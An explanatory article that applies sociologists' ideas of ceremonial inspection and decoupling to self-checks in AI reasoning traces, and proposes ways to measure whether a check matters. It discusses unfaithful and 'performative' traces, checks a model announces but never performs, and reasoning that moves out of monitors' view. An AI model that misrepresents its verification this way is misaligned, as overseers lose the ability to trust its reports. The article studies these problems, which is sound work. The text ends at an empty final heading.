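# Ceremonial self-checking in AI reasoning traces

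## What is a reasoning trace, and what counts as a self-check?

Ceremonial self-checking occurs when an AI language model writes passages that look like checks on its own work but have no effect on its answer. Many current language models write at length before they answer a question. This text, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, often contains remarks such as "Wait, let me verify." A self-check is a passage in the trace that reads as a test of a result the model produced earlier. This definition depends only on form, so it covers both checks that catch errors and passages that mention a test the model never carries out. The word "ceremonial" comes from organizational sociology, where it describes procedures that an organization keeps up for legitimacy while its actual work goes on without them.

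Real checks are hard to tell from empty ones because a trace both describes a computation and is part of it.

### Tokens, activations and written steps

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes this process for the transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. The network turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a fixed series of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention adds some information from earlier tokens to each vector, and a second operation then transforms each vector separately. The vectors inside the network are called its activations. The network uses the last of them to compute a probability for every possible next token. A sampling program picks one token and adds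 it to the end of the text, and the process repeats on the longer text, so a trace of 5,000 tokens takes 5,000 passes through the network.

A single pass through a model limits the length of calculations in which each step needs the result of the one before. In a model with 40 layers, such a calculation has to fit into roughly 40 rounds, however hard the problem is. Attention in each layer draws only on what the layer below has produced, so a result that first appears in the upper layers cannot reach the lower ones. Once the model writes the result down, the token enters at the bottom on the next pass and the calculation can continue. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) therefore describes each written token as a kind of recurrent state. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues,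 2024) explains that the number of layers bounds the amount of serial computation unless the model writes out intermediate steps, in which case the amount grows with the number of steps.

Complexity theory makes the difference precise. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that, under common assumptions about numerical precision, a transformer that answers at once can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, which circuits with a fixed number of stages can solve. If the number of written tokens can grow polynomially with input length, one idealized kind of transformer can solve every problem that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. Most researchers believe the second class is much larger, but nobody has proved it.

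In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, to multiply whole numbers. Without written steps, it began to struggle when multiplying two three-digit numbers and failed completely on larger ones. With written steps, it was almost always right. The researchers then removed everything except numbers and symbols from the traces, which made them unreadable but hardly changed accuracy. The trace helped this model by giving it a place to store intermediate values. Words like "let me check" are among those it could do without, but multiplication follows a fixed procedure, so words have little chance to change what happens next.

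Tokens can help a model even when they store nothing legible. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Pfau and colleagues replaced the written steps with rows of dots. On certain artificial tasks, the model did as well as with a real chain of thought, because the network could still compute during its passes over the dots. The gain is limited, since dots do not take a transformer beyond the complexity class TC⁰. Still, the result means that a long passage of checking could in principle help a model through the extra passes alone, regardless of its content.

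How much a model has to write depends on the model. Korbak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, describe the trace as a working memory that long serial reasoning must pass through, but models can do more and more reasoning without it. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that the newest models solve increasingly hard problems with no visible reasoning. According to a Chinese news report on these tests, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written working that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes, while earlier models had reached only about 6 minutes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to better pretraining and to some changes in architecture. When a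 model can solve a problem this way, it may have its answer before the trace begins, and every check in the trace would then come after the answer.

### Reasoning models and the "aha moment"

At first, users got models to write chains of thought by adding "Let's think step by step" to a question or putting a few worked examples before it. The model then wrote out intermediate steps it would otherwise have skipped. Reasoning models write long traces without being asked because their developers have trained them to, usually by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behavior more likely. OpenAI's o1 was the first prominent reasoning model. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel et al., 2025) notes that OpenAI disclosed neither o1's traces nor its training recipe, so outside study began in earnest only after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 with visible traces in January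 2025.

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes the training of a preliminary version, R1-Zero. For each question, the model wrote 16 outputs, each consisting of a trace and an answer. A simple program compared each answer with the known solution. It gave 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*. A second reward covered only the format, such as placing the reasoning between the right markers, and nobody graded the reasoning itself. The first reward is an outcome reward, meaning that it depends only on whether the final answer is correct.

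The training algorithm then scored each output against the others for the same question, by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and ignoring the format reward, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct output scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the correct outputs more probable and the wrong ones less so. Every sentence in a successful trace gets the same score, including any self-checks.

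R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training, and its traces became much longer. The passage that made self-checking famous comes from an intermediate stage of this training. The problem was to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x. The model squared the equation twice, arrived at a fourth-degree equation, and wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then went back to the original equation and began squaring again. DeepSeek-AI presented the episode as a sign that the model had learned to rethink from rewards for correct answers alone.

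The episode shows less than its fame suggests. The algebra before the interruption contains no mistake, and the published example breaks off before reaching an answer. It documents a new way of writing but doesn't show whether such moments improve answers.

DeepSeek-AI also counted reflective terms, using a list drawn up by three experts that includes "wait," "verify" and "mistake." The count rose five- to sevenfold over training. But the list also includes "but" and "however," and longer traces have more room for all of these words. "Wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between training steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. At about step 8,200 the developers doubled the maximum output length, and they report that output length jumped at that point. Some of the spike may therefore be due to longer outputs.

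DeepSeek partly chose the tone of the traces in R1, the version that the public used. Before R1's reinforcement learning, DeepSeek trained it on thousands of examples written in a conversational, human-like style. Marjanović and colleagues therefore warn that human-seeming patterns in R1's traces may owe much to the selection of its training data. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek toned down the human-like language in its descriptions after peer review. A "Hmm, let me double-check" in such a trace is weak evidence of anything beyond a learned style.

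### Checks on the way to an answer and checks after it

The following trace is invented, but its form is typical. The question is how many seats are usable in a hall with 17 rows of 24 seats if 39 seats are broken.

> 17 rows of 24. 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 58. No, 17 × 4 is 68. So 340 + 68 = 408 seats. Minus the broken ones, 408 − 39 = 369. So the answer should be 369. Wait, let me check that. 369 + 39 = 408, and 408 ÷ 24 = 17. Yes, that works. The answer is 369.

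The trace contains two self-checks. "No, 17 × 4 is 68" is a local check of a single step, before any answer exists. The passage that opens with "Wait" is a global check of a candidate answer. Here the local check corrected an error that would have affected everything after it, and the global check left the answer unchanged.

Early descriptions of reasoning traces concentrated on the global kind. Marjanović and colleagues found that R1's traces follow a regular order. R1 restates the problem, works through a long first cycle to an interim answer, reconsiders that answer in further cycles, and then makes a final decision. In one of their examples, a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fiber and half that much white. R1 quickly gets 3 bolts, then reconsiders what "half that much" refers to three times and gets 3 each time. The researchers call this repeated return to the same point "rumination".

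Local checks are more common than checks of a final answer. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, divided 1,260 traces into small steps and labeled the relations between them. They found 19.1 local checks per trace and 6.1 checks of a final answer. In one chemistry example, the model first calculates the mass of a molecular fragment as 31, then stops and recalculates it as 45. The counts are rough, because another language model did most of the labeling and its links between steps matched human labels only moderately well. The gap is still wide enough that a study looking only at what happens after the first answer would leave out most of the checks.

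A reader can't tell what a check does from its wording alone. If the last check in the invented trace were replaced with "Wait, let me check that. Yes, 369 is right," the trace would end the same way, but the check would contain no arithmetic. Even when a check does include arithmetic, the model might have already settled on its answer.

### Faithfulness, validity and three kinds of test

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) calls a trace faithful when it reflects the intermediate information that the model relied on to reach its answer, and valid when its steps are correct under the rules of the subject and consistent with one another and with the conclusion. If a model writes 17 × 4 = 58, uses the 58, and ends at 359, its trace is faithful but invalid. If a model has the correct answer, 369, available in its activations from the start and then writes out correct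 arithmetic that plays no part in producing the answer, its trace is valid but unfaithful. A reader can check the validity of this arithmetic with a calculator, but measuring faithfulness, which is a matter of degree, requires an experiment on the model.

Researchers have three main tools for this. One is the probe, a small classifier trained to read a piece of information, such as the coming answer, from a model's activations. Zhu and colleagues used probes on a model that was finding the best path through a grid of numbers. They could recover the next value the model would store, but only from around layer 20 onward. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

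Early answering means cutting a trace short and making the model answer at once. If the invented trace is cut just before "Wait" and the model answers 369, the global check did not change the answer. But that alone doesn't show the check was ceremonial, because a careful check of a correct answer would also leave it unchanged.

To separate the two cases, one has to edit the trace, for instance by changing 369 to 379, and let the model continue. A working check should then find the error. Amii's *Unreliable narrators* (2026) explains that such edits are possible because a restarted model continues from altered text just as it would from its own. Zhu and colleagues changed a carried digit from 2 to 4 partway through 8,493 × 7, and the model went on to 59,471 instead of the correct 59,451, so it was using the written digit. When they changed a carried digit in a multiplication by 1, the result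 stayed the same because the model had copied the other number. The answer can therefore depend on only some of the steps in a trace.

All three tools require access that outsiders often lack. Probes require the model's activations, which, as Nwadike and colleagues point out, the developers of many leading models do not share. Early answering and edits require the full trace and a way to restart the model from a chosen point in it. Some commercial products show users only a summary of the trace. A summary may omit a check, or describe a page of recalculation and a bare "yes, that's right" in the same words, and researchers cannot use it to cut or edit the original trace. Outside researchers have therefore relied heavily on models with public weights, such as R1 and the Qwen family.

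## What do sociologists mean by ceremony and decoupling?

The sociological idea of ceremony grew out of the question of why organizations have so many official procedures that seem to have little to do with their daily work. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) separated an organization's formal structure from its activities. The formal structure consists of departments, job titles, programs and written policies, along with the goals that link them on paper. The activities are what people actually do day to day.

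Earlier theorists, drawing on the sociologist Max Weber, argued that formal structure spread because organizations had more to coordinate as markets and states grew, and those with written rules and clear lines of authority coordinated better than their rivals. But researchers who studied organizations closely kept finding that people broke the rules, didn't carry out decisions and made inspections too vague to control anything. If formal structure often fails to govern the work, its usefulness can't fully explain why it is so common.

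### Legitimacy and its conflict with efficiency

Meyer and Rowan argue that organizations take much of their structure ready-made from society. Laws, professions, schools and public opinion carry ideas about what a properly run organization has, such as a personnel department or a set of safety rules. Meyer and Rowan call these ideas myths because people take them for granted whether or not anyone has checked that they help, not because they are false. In Proposition 1 of the article, they claim that organizations form and grow by building such ideas into their structure. For example, once psychologists had a theory of personnel selection and certified specialists in it, personnel departments appeared in all sorts of organizations.

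In return, the organization gains legitimacy: outsiders and its own members accept it as proper and don't question its conduct. Legitimacy makes it easier to get loans, donations and investment. Proposition 3 holds that organizations with the approved procedures get more resources and are more likely to survive. Meyer and Rowan add that this is true regardless of how efficient the organizations are. A company may win over investors by employing economists even if nobody reads or believes their analyses. If the company's plans fail, its managers can use the same analyses to show that they acted prudently.

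The approved procedures often interfere with the work. They are general, so they may not fit a particular case, as when a curriculum that the government requires doesn't suit the students in one classroom. They also cost money. A bus company has to serve its required routes even when few people ride them, and a university that hires a Nobel Prize winner gains prestige but gets less teaching for its money. Procedures from different sources can contradict one another.

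Under Meyer and Rowan's Proposition 4, an organization decouples its formal structure from its work by keeping the procedures in the structure while letting staff work as the situation requires. Meyer and Rowan regard four alternatives as only partial solutions. The organization could refuse to adopt the procedures, but it would lose support. It could follow them rigidly and cut itself off from outsiders, but they would soon notice that it was functioning badly. It could admit openly that its structure doesn't fit its work, or promise to reform, but either would imply that the present structure is wrong.

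Schools and hospitals are the article's main examples. "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients," Meyer and Rowan write, and schools "produce students, not learning." A hospital can show that a qualified doctor treated each patient by an accepted method, and a school can show that certified teachers taught the required subjects. But this doesn't establish whether the patient recovered or the student learned. Meyer and Rowan add that hospitals try to ignore data on cure rates and schools play down measures of achievement, because such data could expose a gap between procedure and result.

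### Ceremonial inspection

Inspection is itself an approved procedure, so an organization that refused all of it would look suspicious. But a thorough inspector might find that the work did not match the formal structure. Meyer and Rowan propose that organizations which depend on legitimacy try to keep inspection and evaluation to a minimum (Proposition 6), and they argue that what remains becomes ceremonial. A school inspector, for instance, might confirm that every teacher has a certificate and that the timetable lists the required subjects, and then leave without watching a lesson.

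Outsiders such as accrediting agencies, boards of trustees and government departments often go along with this. They accept credentials and vague goals at face value, partly because a close inspection implies that someone may be incompetent or dishonest. Meyer and Rowan observed that the US federal government paid for evaluations of social programs run by state, local and private bodies, but usually did not evaluate programs it fully controlled.

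A "logic of confidence and good faith" takes the place of inspection. Managers assume that the staff are doing their jobs properly, the staff assume the same of managers, and outsiders assume it of the whole organization. Managers leave difficult work to professionals, whose training serves as a reason not to inspect it. People also protect one another's standing by staying away from situations that might embarrass someone, keeping quiet about what they see, or acting as if they had not seen it. The sociologist Erving Goffman called these behaviors avoidance, discretion and overlooking.

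Meyer and Rowan deny that this confidence is fraudulent. People trusted to do a job often feel obliged to make it work, and they solve problems informally in ways the official rules would not allow. A school with purely ceremonial inspections may therefore have excellent teaching, though the inspections provide no evidence of it.

Decoupling should be most common where results are hard to evaluate. Buyers and governments can test cars, so a carmaker whose procedures produce bad cars will eventually suffer. It is much harder to show that a high school has educated a student badly. When outsiders can't judge the result, they judge the procedure, and the organization can satisfy them with the procedure alone. Meyer and Rowan caution that the difficulty of evaluating a kind of work can change. In their account, American schools once provided specific training that people judged by strict standards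 of efficiency, and later provided loosely defined services that people judged by certificates.

The article is a theoretical essay that illustrates these claims but does not test them. It ends with proposals for research, such as a study of whether banks lend more to companies that attach econometric projections to their plans.

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, developed the point about inspection in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997). In Britain in the 1980s and early 1990s, auditing had spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and local government. Power argued that auditors in these places seldom examined the work itself and instead examined the organization's systems for controlling it, for instance whether it had set targets, written down its procedures and kept records of its reviews. He called this the "control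 of control." It rewards organizations for making themselves auditable, which they can do by producing the right records. The audit reassures the public, but it is hard to tell how much the auditors found, because there is rarely an independent measure of what a good audit would have caught.

Power described two ways such audits can fail. In one, the organization decouples the audit from its work, often by giving a few officials the job of dealing with auditors while everyone else carries on as before. In the other, which Power called colonization, the audit changes the work, and staff start to pursue whatever the auditors can measure. Meyer and Rowan had mainly described inspections that leave the work unchanged, but under colonization an inspection can change the work greatly without improving it.

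### Two kinds of decoupling

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argue that sociologists had concentrated on policy–practice decoupling, a gap between what an organization has adopted and what its members do. They had paid less attention to means–ends decoupling, a gap between what the members do and what it is meant to achieve. Suppose a hospital introduces a hygiene checklist to reduce infections. If nurses tick the boxes without doing the tasks, the hospital has decoupled policy from practice. If they do every task but the infections come from a faulty ventilation system that the list leaves out, it has decoupled means from ends.

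The two gaps require different evidence. An observer has to watch nurses work to find the ones who only tick boxes. If the checklist itself is useless, watching them would only suggest that all was well, so someone has to measure infections and work out what causes them. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) calls for the same shift in research on corporate social responsibility, from asking whether companies carry out their programs to asking how the programs affect the environment and society.

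Bromley and Powell believe that means–ends decoupling is now the more common and more consequential kind. Demands for accountability and transparency increasingly press organizations to do what their policies say, even where nobody knows whether the policies work. Bromley and Powell expect such organizations to develop ever more complex internal structures, to be constantly reforming, and to divert resources from their main goals to monitoring and evaluation. They base their claim about how common this is on a review of existing research, not a count. Their argument still qualifies Meyer and Rowan's prediction, because an organization whose results are hard to evaluate may carry out its procedures in full and achieve nothing by doing so.

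### A measured case: share buybacks

Decoupling is hard to measure because a researcher has to observe both the procedure and the work. *Uninhibited Institutionalisms* (Alvesson, Hallett and Spicer, 2019) says that many of the large quantitative studies that followed Meyer and Rowan recorded only whether organizations had adopted a procedure. Those studies showed that procedures spread, but not whether anyone used them.

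Share buybacks allow a direct comparison between what a company announces and what it does. In a buyback, a company returns cash to its shareholders by buying its own shares. The company announces a plan, approved by its board, that sets how many shares it may buy. But the plan sets no schedule, and the company is free to buy only a few shares or none. In the late 1980s, American investors were pressing companies to show that managers served shareholders' interests, and a buyback plan was a popular way to do so.

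Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, followed 412 large and medium-sized US companies from 1985 to 1991. These companies adopted 544 buyback plans between September 1986 and December 1990, compared with 148 in the previous five years. In each year that a plan was open, companies bought an average of 9 percent of the shares they could still buy under it. Under their earlier plans, they made an average of 43 percent of the authorized purchases. Most companies thus fell well short of what they had announced, though many bought a substantial amount.

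The researchers then asked which companies fell furthest short. They expected the chief executive's power to matter, because money that goes to shareholders is money the chief executive can no longer spend on expanding the company. Their index of this power combined four measures:

- how long the chief executive had served compared with the directors
- what portion of the board had joined after the chief executive took office
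- whether the chief executive also chaired the board
- how much stock the directors owned

They also recorded which companies shared directors, since a director who had seen one company leave a plan unfulfilled might bring the idea to another. Their statistical model adjusted for cash flow, debt, size, performance and industry, and for possible differences between companies that adopt buyback plans and those that don't.

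A company whose chief executive was more powerful by about one standard deviation bought about 0.4 percentage points less of its plan per year, a statistically significant but small difference compared with the average of 9 percent. Shared directors made more difference. A company whose directors linked it to firms that had bought none of their announced shares bought about 2 percentage points less per year than one linked to firms that had bought all of theirs, and the gap was larger when the chief executive was powerful. Westphal and Zajac conclude that decoupling can serve the interests of an organization's leaders, whereas Meyer and Rowan presented it mainly as a solution for the whole organization.

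A company may sincerely plan a buyback and then need the money for a lawsuit, a price war or a new research project. Westphal and Zajac reply that such events happen more or less at random, so they wouldn't produce the patterns the two found. This is a fair defense of the patterns, but it doesn't show how many of the unfinished plans were ceremonial from the start. *Some stock repurchase plans just empty promises*, from the University of Illinois News Bureau, describes research by the finance professor David Ikenberry, who found that a few companies seemed to be misleading investors but that the vast majority of programs were well intentioned.

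Intention may be the wrong test for decoupling. *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) draws on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational corporations. Companies under identical pressures decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without coordination across the firm, the gap was sometimes deliberate and sometimes unplanned. A gap between policy and practice therefore doesn't show that anyone meant to deceive.

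A later change in US law bears on Meyer and Rowan's claim that decoupling depends on weak inspection. From January 2004, the Securities and Exchange Commission required companies to report how many of their own shares they had bought in the past quarter. *The Effect of Enhanced Disclosure on Open Market Stock Repurchases* (2007) tracked 365 buyback programs announced in 2004 and found that companies were more likely to complete them than before the rule. Other conditions may also have changed, but the result is what one would expect if some companies had left their plans unfinished because nobody could see whether they bought the shares.

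### Real effects and later enforcement

A ceremonial procedure can have consequences, although the word "ceremonial" suggests otherwise. In *Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, Westphal and Zajac (1998) used ten years of data from more than 400 corporations to examine long-term incentive plans, which are supposed to tie executives' pay to shareholders' interests. Stockholders reacted favorably when a company adopted such a plan, even if the company never put it into practice. Adopting a plan, even an unused one, also made the company less likely to later make reforms that would have weakened the chief executive's control over the board.

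How much a ceremony achieves depends on what its audience believes. Kellogg Insight's *(When and How) Do Markets Learn?* (2008) describes further research by Zajac and Westphal in which investors' reactions to buyback announcements went from negative to positive in the mid-1980s, as beliefs about good corporate practice changed. This fits Meyer and Rowan's argument, which requires ceremonies to bring in support and resources. But it also means that a procedure is ceremonial only in relation to a stated purpose. An incentive plan, for example, can be ceremonial as a way of setting pay but highly effective at pleasing investors.

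Another objection is that decoupling may not last, because someone can later decide to enforce an unused rule. Tim Hallett's *The Myth Incarnate* (2010) is based on two years of observation in an urban elementary school in the United States. Accountability had long been an official ideal there, but teachers ran their classrooms largely as they saw fit until a new principal began to hold them accountable. Mark Carrigan's *Inhabited institutionalism* (2020) calls this process "recoupling," in which teachers and administrators bring everyday work back into line with policy.

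The teachers called the result "turmoil." They lost routines they had relied on, and open conflict broke out at the school. Cleckner and Hallett (2022), in *Inhabited Institutionalism*, explain that tight coupling can even threaten an organization's legitimacy if its members see the newly enforced practices as ineffective or insincere. Hallett's study covers a single school, so it can't show how often enforcement has this effect. But it gives some support to Meyer and Rowan's view that the gap between rules and work had been preventing conflict, and it shows that people can turn a ceremonial rule into a working one without changing its wording.

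## When should a model's self-check be called ceremonial?

A self-check in a reasoning trace is ceremonial if it makes no difference to the model's final answer and would have made none even if the result it examined had been wrong. For a check to work, its verdict must depend on whether the result is right, and the final answer must depend on the verdict.

This definition is an adaptation, not an established measure. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) and *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) apply the sociologists' ideas of ceremony and decoupling to the ethics work of technology companies. The definition extends these ideas to a single model, which they fit imperfectly.

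### Detection and response

Each link is a difference between two conditional probabilities, where P(A | B) means the probability of A when B is the case. The link from the result to the verdict is detection:

detection = P(verdict "wrong" | result wrong) − P(verdict "wrong" | result right)

A check that catches every error and never rejects a right result scores 1. A model that always writes "Yes, that's right" scores 0. The formula subtracts false alarms so that a model that rejects everything also scores 0, even though it catches every error. *VerifierBench* (2026), which tests the checking programs that language models write for software agents, uses a score of the same form, with 0 for a constant verdict and 100 for perfect agreement with the truth.

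The link from the verdict to the answer is response:

response = P(answer changes | verdict "wrong") − P(answer changes | verdict "right")

Here an answer counts as changed if it differs from the one the checked result would have led to. To measure whether the answer responds to the check's verdict, a researcher has to keep the checked result the same and alter only the verdict. Otherwise something else, such as uncertainty already present in the model's activations, might cause both the verdict and the new answer.

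In the invented trace about the hall, the model reached 369 seats and then checked it. Suppose a researcher restarts the model just before the check, 100 times with 369 in the trace and 100 times with 379. The verdict is "wrong" in 5 of the runs with 369 and 85 of the runs with 379, so detection is 0.80. The researcher then leaves 379 in the trace and writes the verdict by hand. The model gives a different answer in 90 of 100 runs after "No, that's wrong" and in 10 of 100 after "Yes, that works," so response is also 0.80.

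If the correctness of the result affects the answer only through the check's verdict, the check's whole effect is the product of the two numbers. Here that is 0.64, the difference between the model's 78 percent chance of dropping a wrong result and its 14 percent chance of dropping a right one. If either number is zero, the check has no effect and is ceremonial. There is no natural cutoff above zero, so how well a check works is a matter of degree.

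The condition about the verdict can fail even when the final answer is correct. For example, the model might write "Yes, 379 is right" and then answer 369, because the correct number was in its activations all along. The check had nothing to do with the correct answer, so a researcher has to record the verdict as well as the answer.

A verdict can also be right for a bad reason. *When Verification Fails* (2026) tested self-verification on 198 graduate-level science questions. The verifier rejected 75 of 129 wrong solutions but identified the actual error in only 19 of them. The paper calls the other 56 "lucky catches." The verifier also rejected 26 of the 69 right solutions, so detection, the difference between the two rejection rates, is about 0.20. By the two-link definition, this check is weak but not empty, because a rejection is some evidence that a solution is wrong. It is a poor guide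 to repair, though, because the verifier usually misidentifies the error.

### Unexecuted and ineffective checks

Bromley and Powell's two kinds of decoupling suggest two ways for a check to be ceremonial. In an unexecuted check, the model announces a test in its trace but doesn't carry it out. In an ineffective check, the model carries out a test that can't find the error. A check is also ineffective if it finds the error and the model keeps the result anyway, though this case fits Bromley and Powell's scheme less neatly.

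In *Verification Behavior Across Five Qwen2.5-Instruct Checkpoints*, Yin (2026) asked models to assess three short reports, each with a flaw in its reasoning. Some prompts included a seven-step protocol that told the model to make a prediction, carry out a check and verify key results by another method. Among the four larger models, all 60 responses under the protocol contained a section on predictions or limits, and none of the 60 responses to ordinary prompts did. But only one response in each group carried out a diagnostic test.

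The one test under the protocol was ineffective. The report claimed that users of an app were highly satisfied, based on a survey in which 89 percent of respondents were daily users, compared with 22 percent of all users. The model calculated a margin of error for the average score and got the arithmetic slightly wrong. Even a correct margin of error would not have accounted for the survey's overrepresentation of daily users, which was the real problem.

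Yin's study is small and examines visible answers from ordinary chat models rather than the traces of reasoning models. Some responses without a test also contained good criticism, such as one pointing out that a report on successful startups needed data on failed ones. The study shows that a prompt can easily produce the form of checking without the substance, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in reasoning traces.

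A model may carry out a check in full and still repeat its mistake. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, had six models answer questions about medical images and then judge their own answers in a fresh session. On average, the models accepted 71 percent of their wrong answers. When they solved the questions again without seeing their earlier answers, they made the same or a compatible error 79 percent of the time. A check can also fail because the model lacks a fact it needs. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) tested a procedure in which models drafted an answer, wrote questions to test it, answered those questions separately and revised the draft. On one task, about the energy involved in forming a compound, the error rate was 29.5 percent with this procedure and 31.3 percent without it, which the paper counts as no improvement. The models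 had no reference value to compare their answers with.

Jin and colleagues also found that every model was more likely to accept its own errors than those of other models, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. In experiments like the one with 379, the model may therefore catch the inserted error more easily than one of its own, because it would not necessarily have made that error itself.

A reader can't always tell from the text whether the model carried out a test. Networks can compute while processing meaningless dots, so a bare "Yes, that's right" might follow a real comparison inside the network. If such verdicts depend on whether the result is right, and the model's answers depend on the verdicts, the check is working even though its text contains no arithmetic.

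### The silent smoke alarm

When a self-check confirms a right answer, the lack of change doesn't show whether the check was ceremonial, because a good check would also have left the answer alone. Similarly, a smoke alarm that stays silent for a year may be broken, or there may have been no fire.

Some research counts a check as a failure if it finds no error. The labeling rules in *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) class a check as "unsuccessful" if it confirms a correct result, and give "Plugging it back in, it works" as an example. That makes sense for a study of checks that waste computation, but the label doesn't distinguish a working check from a ceremonial one. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) uses more neutral terms, calling a passage of reflection confirmatory if it leaves the answer unchanged and corrective if it turns a wrong answer into a right one.

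Even a fairly good checker will produce few corrective checks if the model is usually right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 90 right on the first attempt. It checks every answer, never rejects a right one, and catches 8 of the 10 errors. It corrects 4 of those and keeps its original answer in the other 4. The table compares this case with one in which the same checker is used but 97 of the first answers are right.

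| | 90 right at first | 97 right at first |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong first answers | 10 | 3 |
| Errors caught | 8 | 2.4 on average |
| Errors repaired | 4 | 1.2 on average |
| Corrective checks, as a share of all checks | 4% | 1.2% |
| Wrong answers repaired, as a share of all wrong answers | 40% | 40% |

The share of checks that correct an error falls by more than two-thirds, even though the checker is as good as before. The share of wrong answers that the checker repairs is therefore a better measure of its quality.

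Kang and colleagues compared the first candidate answer in each trace with the final one. For a 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems rose from 95.2 to 98.4 percent, a gain of 3.2 points that equals two-thirds of the wrong first answers. On the harder 2024 AIME problems, accuracy rose from 89.6 to 90.0 percent, a gain equal to about 4 percent of the wrong first answers. Both shares are net of any right answers that became wrong. The two-thirds figure is uncertain because fewer than 5 percent of first answers were wrong, and human reviewers judged about 6 percent of the extracted candidate answers to be faulty. Some of the apparent corrections may therefore be extraction mistakes.

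Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, separate the quantities that a simple accuracy gain mixes together. Their critique score is the probability that an answer is right after self-correction if it was wrong before. Their confidence level is the probability that it is still right if it was right before. The two combine as follows:

accuracy after = accuracy before × confidence level + (1 − accuracy before) × critique score

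On a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the larger of two Llama 3 models was better at correcting itself. It repaired 48.1 percent of its errors, compared with 44.9 percent for the smaller model, and changed fewer right answers to wrong ones. Self-correction still raised its accuracy by only 2.0 points, compared with 7.1 for the smaller model, because it started at 90.7 percent accuracy and had fewer errors to repair. The smaller model started at 71.0 percent.

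The repair share can also mislead on its own. When Yang and colleagues prompted the smaller model to look for errors, its average critique score over three tasks rose from 29.3 to 48.7 percent, but its confidence level fell from 90.9 to 67.8 percent, because the model became more likely to change any answer. In the main experiments, the researchers prompted self-correction simply by asking the question again, so a lucky second attempt would count as a repair.

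*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest existing measurement of both links. The researchers studied ten AI agents that do tasks by typing commands into a computer. Language models located the first complete solution in each record, and the researchers replayed the commands up to that point and ran the official test on the result. The agents almost always checked their solutions. They detected 61 percent of the wrong solutions and passed 90 percent of the right ones, which puts detection at roughly 0.5. They repaired 49 percent of the errors they detected, or about 30 percent of all wrong solutions.

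That repair rate reflects ability as well as response to the verdict, since an agent may take a verdict seriously and still be unable to solve the task. These agents could also run programs and see the results, so the figures do not apply to a model that checks its work only in a written trace.

### Performative, decorative and post-hoc

Researchers already have several words for passages that seem to do less than they appear to. Each word picks out a somewhat different thing.

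Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, call a trace performative when the model is already strongly confident of its answer but keeps writing without revealing this. They compare what probes and early answering can recover at each point with what another language model can infer from the text so far. The term describes whether the trace discloses the model's confidence, so a performative trace can still contain a working check. For example, a model might be sure of 369 and still add back the 39 broken seats in a way that would have exposed 379 as wrong. Conversely, an uncertain model can write a check that would not catch an error.

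In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) call a step "confabulated" if their estimate of the model's commitment to an answer barely changes during it. They report that the answer never changed during such steps. But they selected the steps because the estimate barely changed, so the finding is little evidence of what a check would have done with a wrong answer.

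The term "decorative" comes from *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which uses it for reasoning steps that have almost no causal effect on the answer. The researchers slightly alter the numbers in a step and measure how much the probability of the model's original answer shifts. They do this with the earlier steps intact and again with the numbers in those steps altered, then average the sizes of the two shifts. The
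second version comes close to testing whether a self-check catches errors, because it shows whether a correct check can preserve the answer despite errors in earlier steps. But the text of the check is copied from the original trace, so the model never gets to check the altered numbers. The score therefore reflects how much the answer depends on the check, but doesn't measure whether the model can detect an error.

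"Post-hoc" describes timing, and a check of a candidate answer has to come after that answer, so timing alone can't show that the check is empty. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) nonetheless treats "post-hoc" as the same idea as "performative", meaning that the model settles on an answer early and then writes a trace that imitates its training data.

### Phan's "verification theatre"

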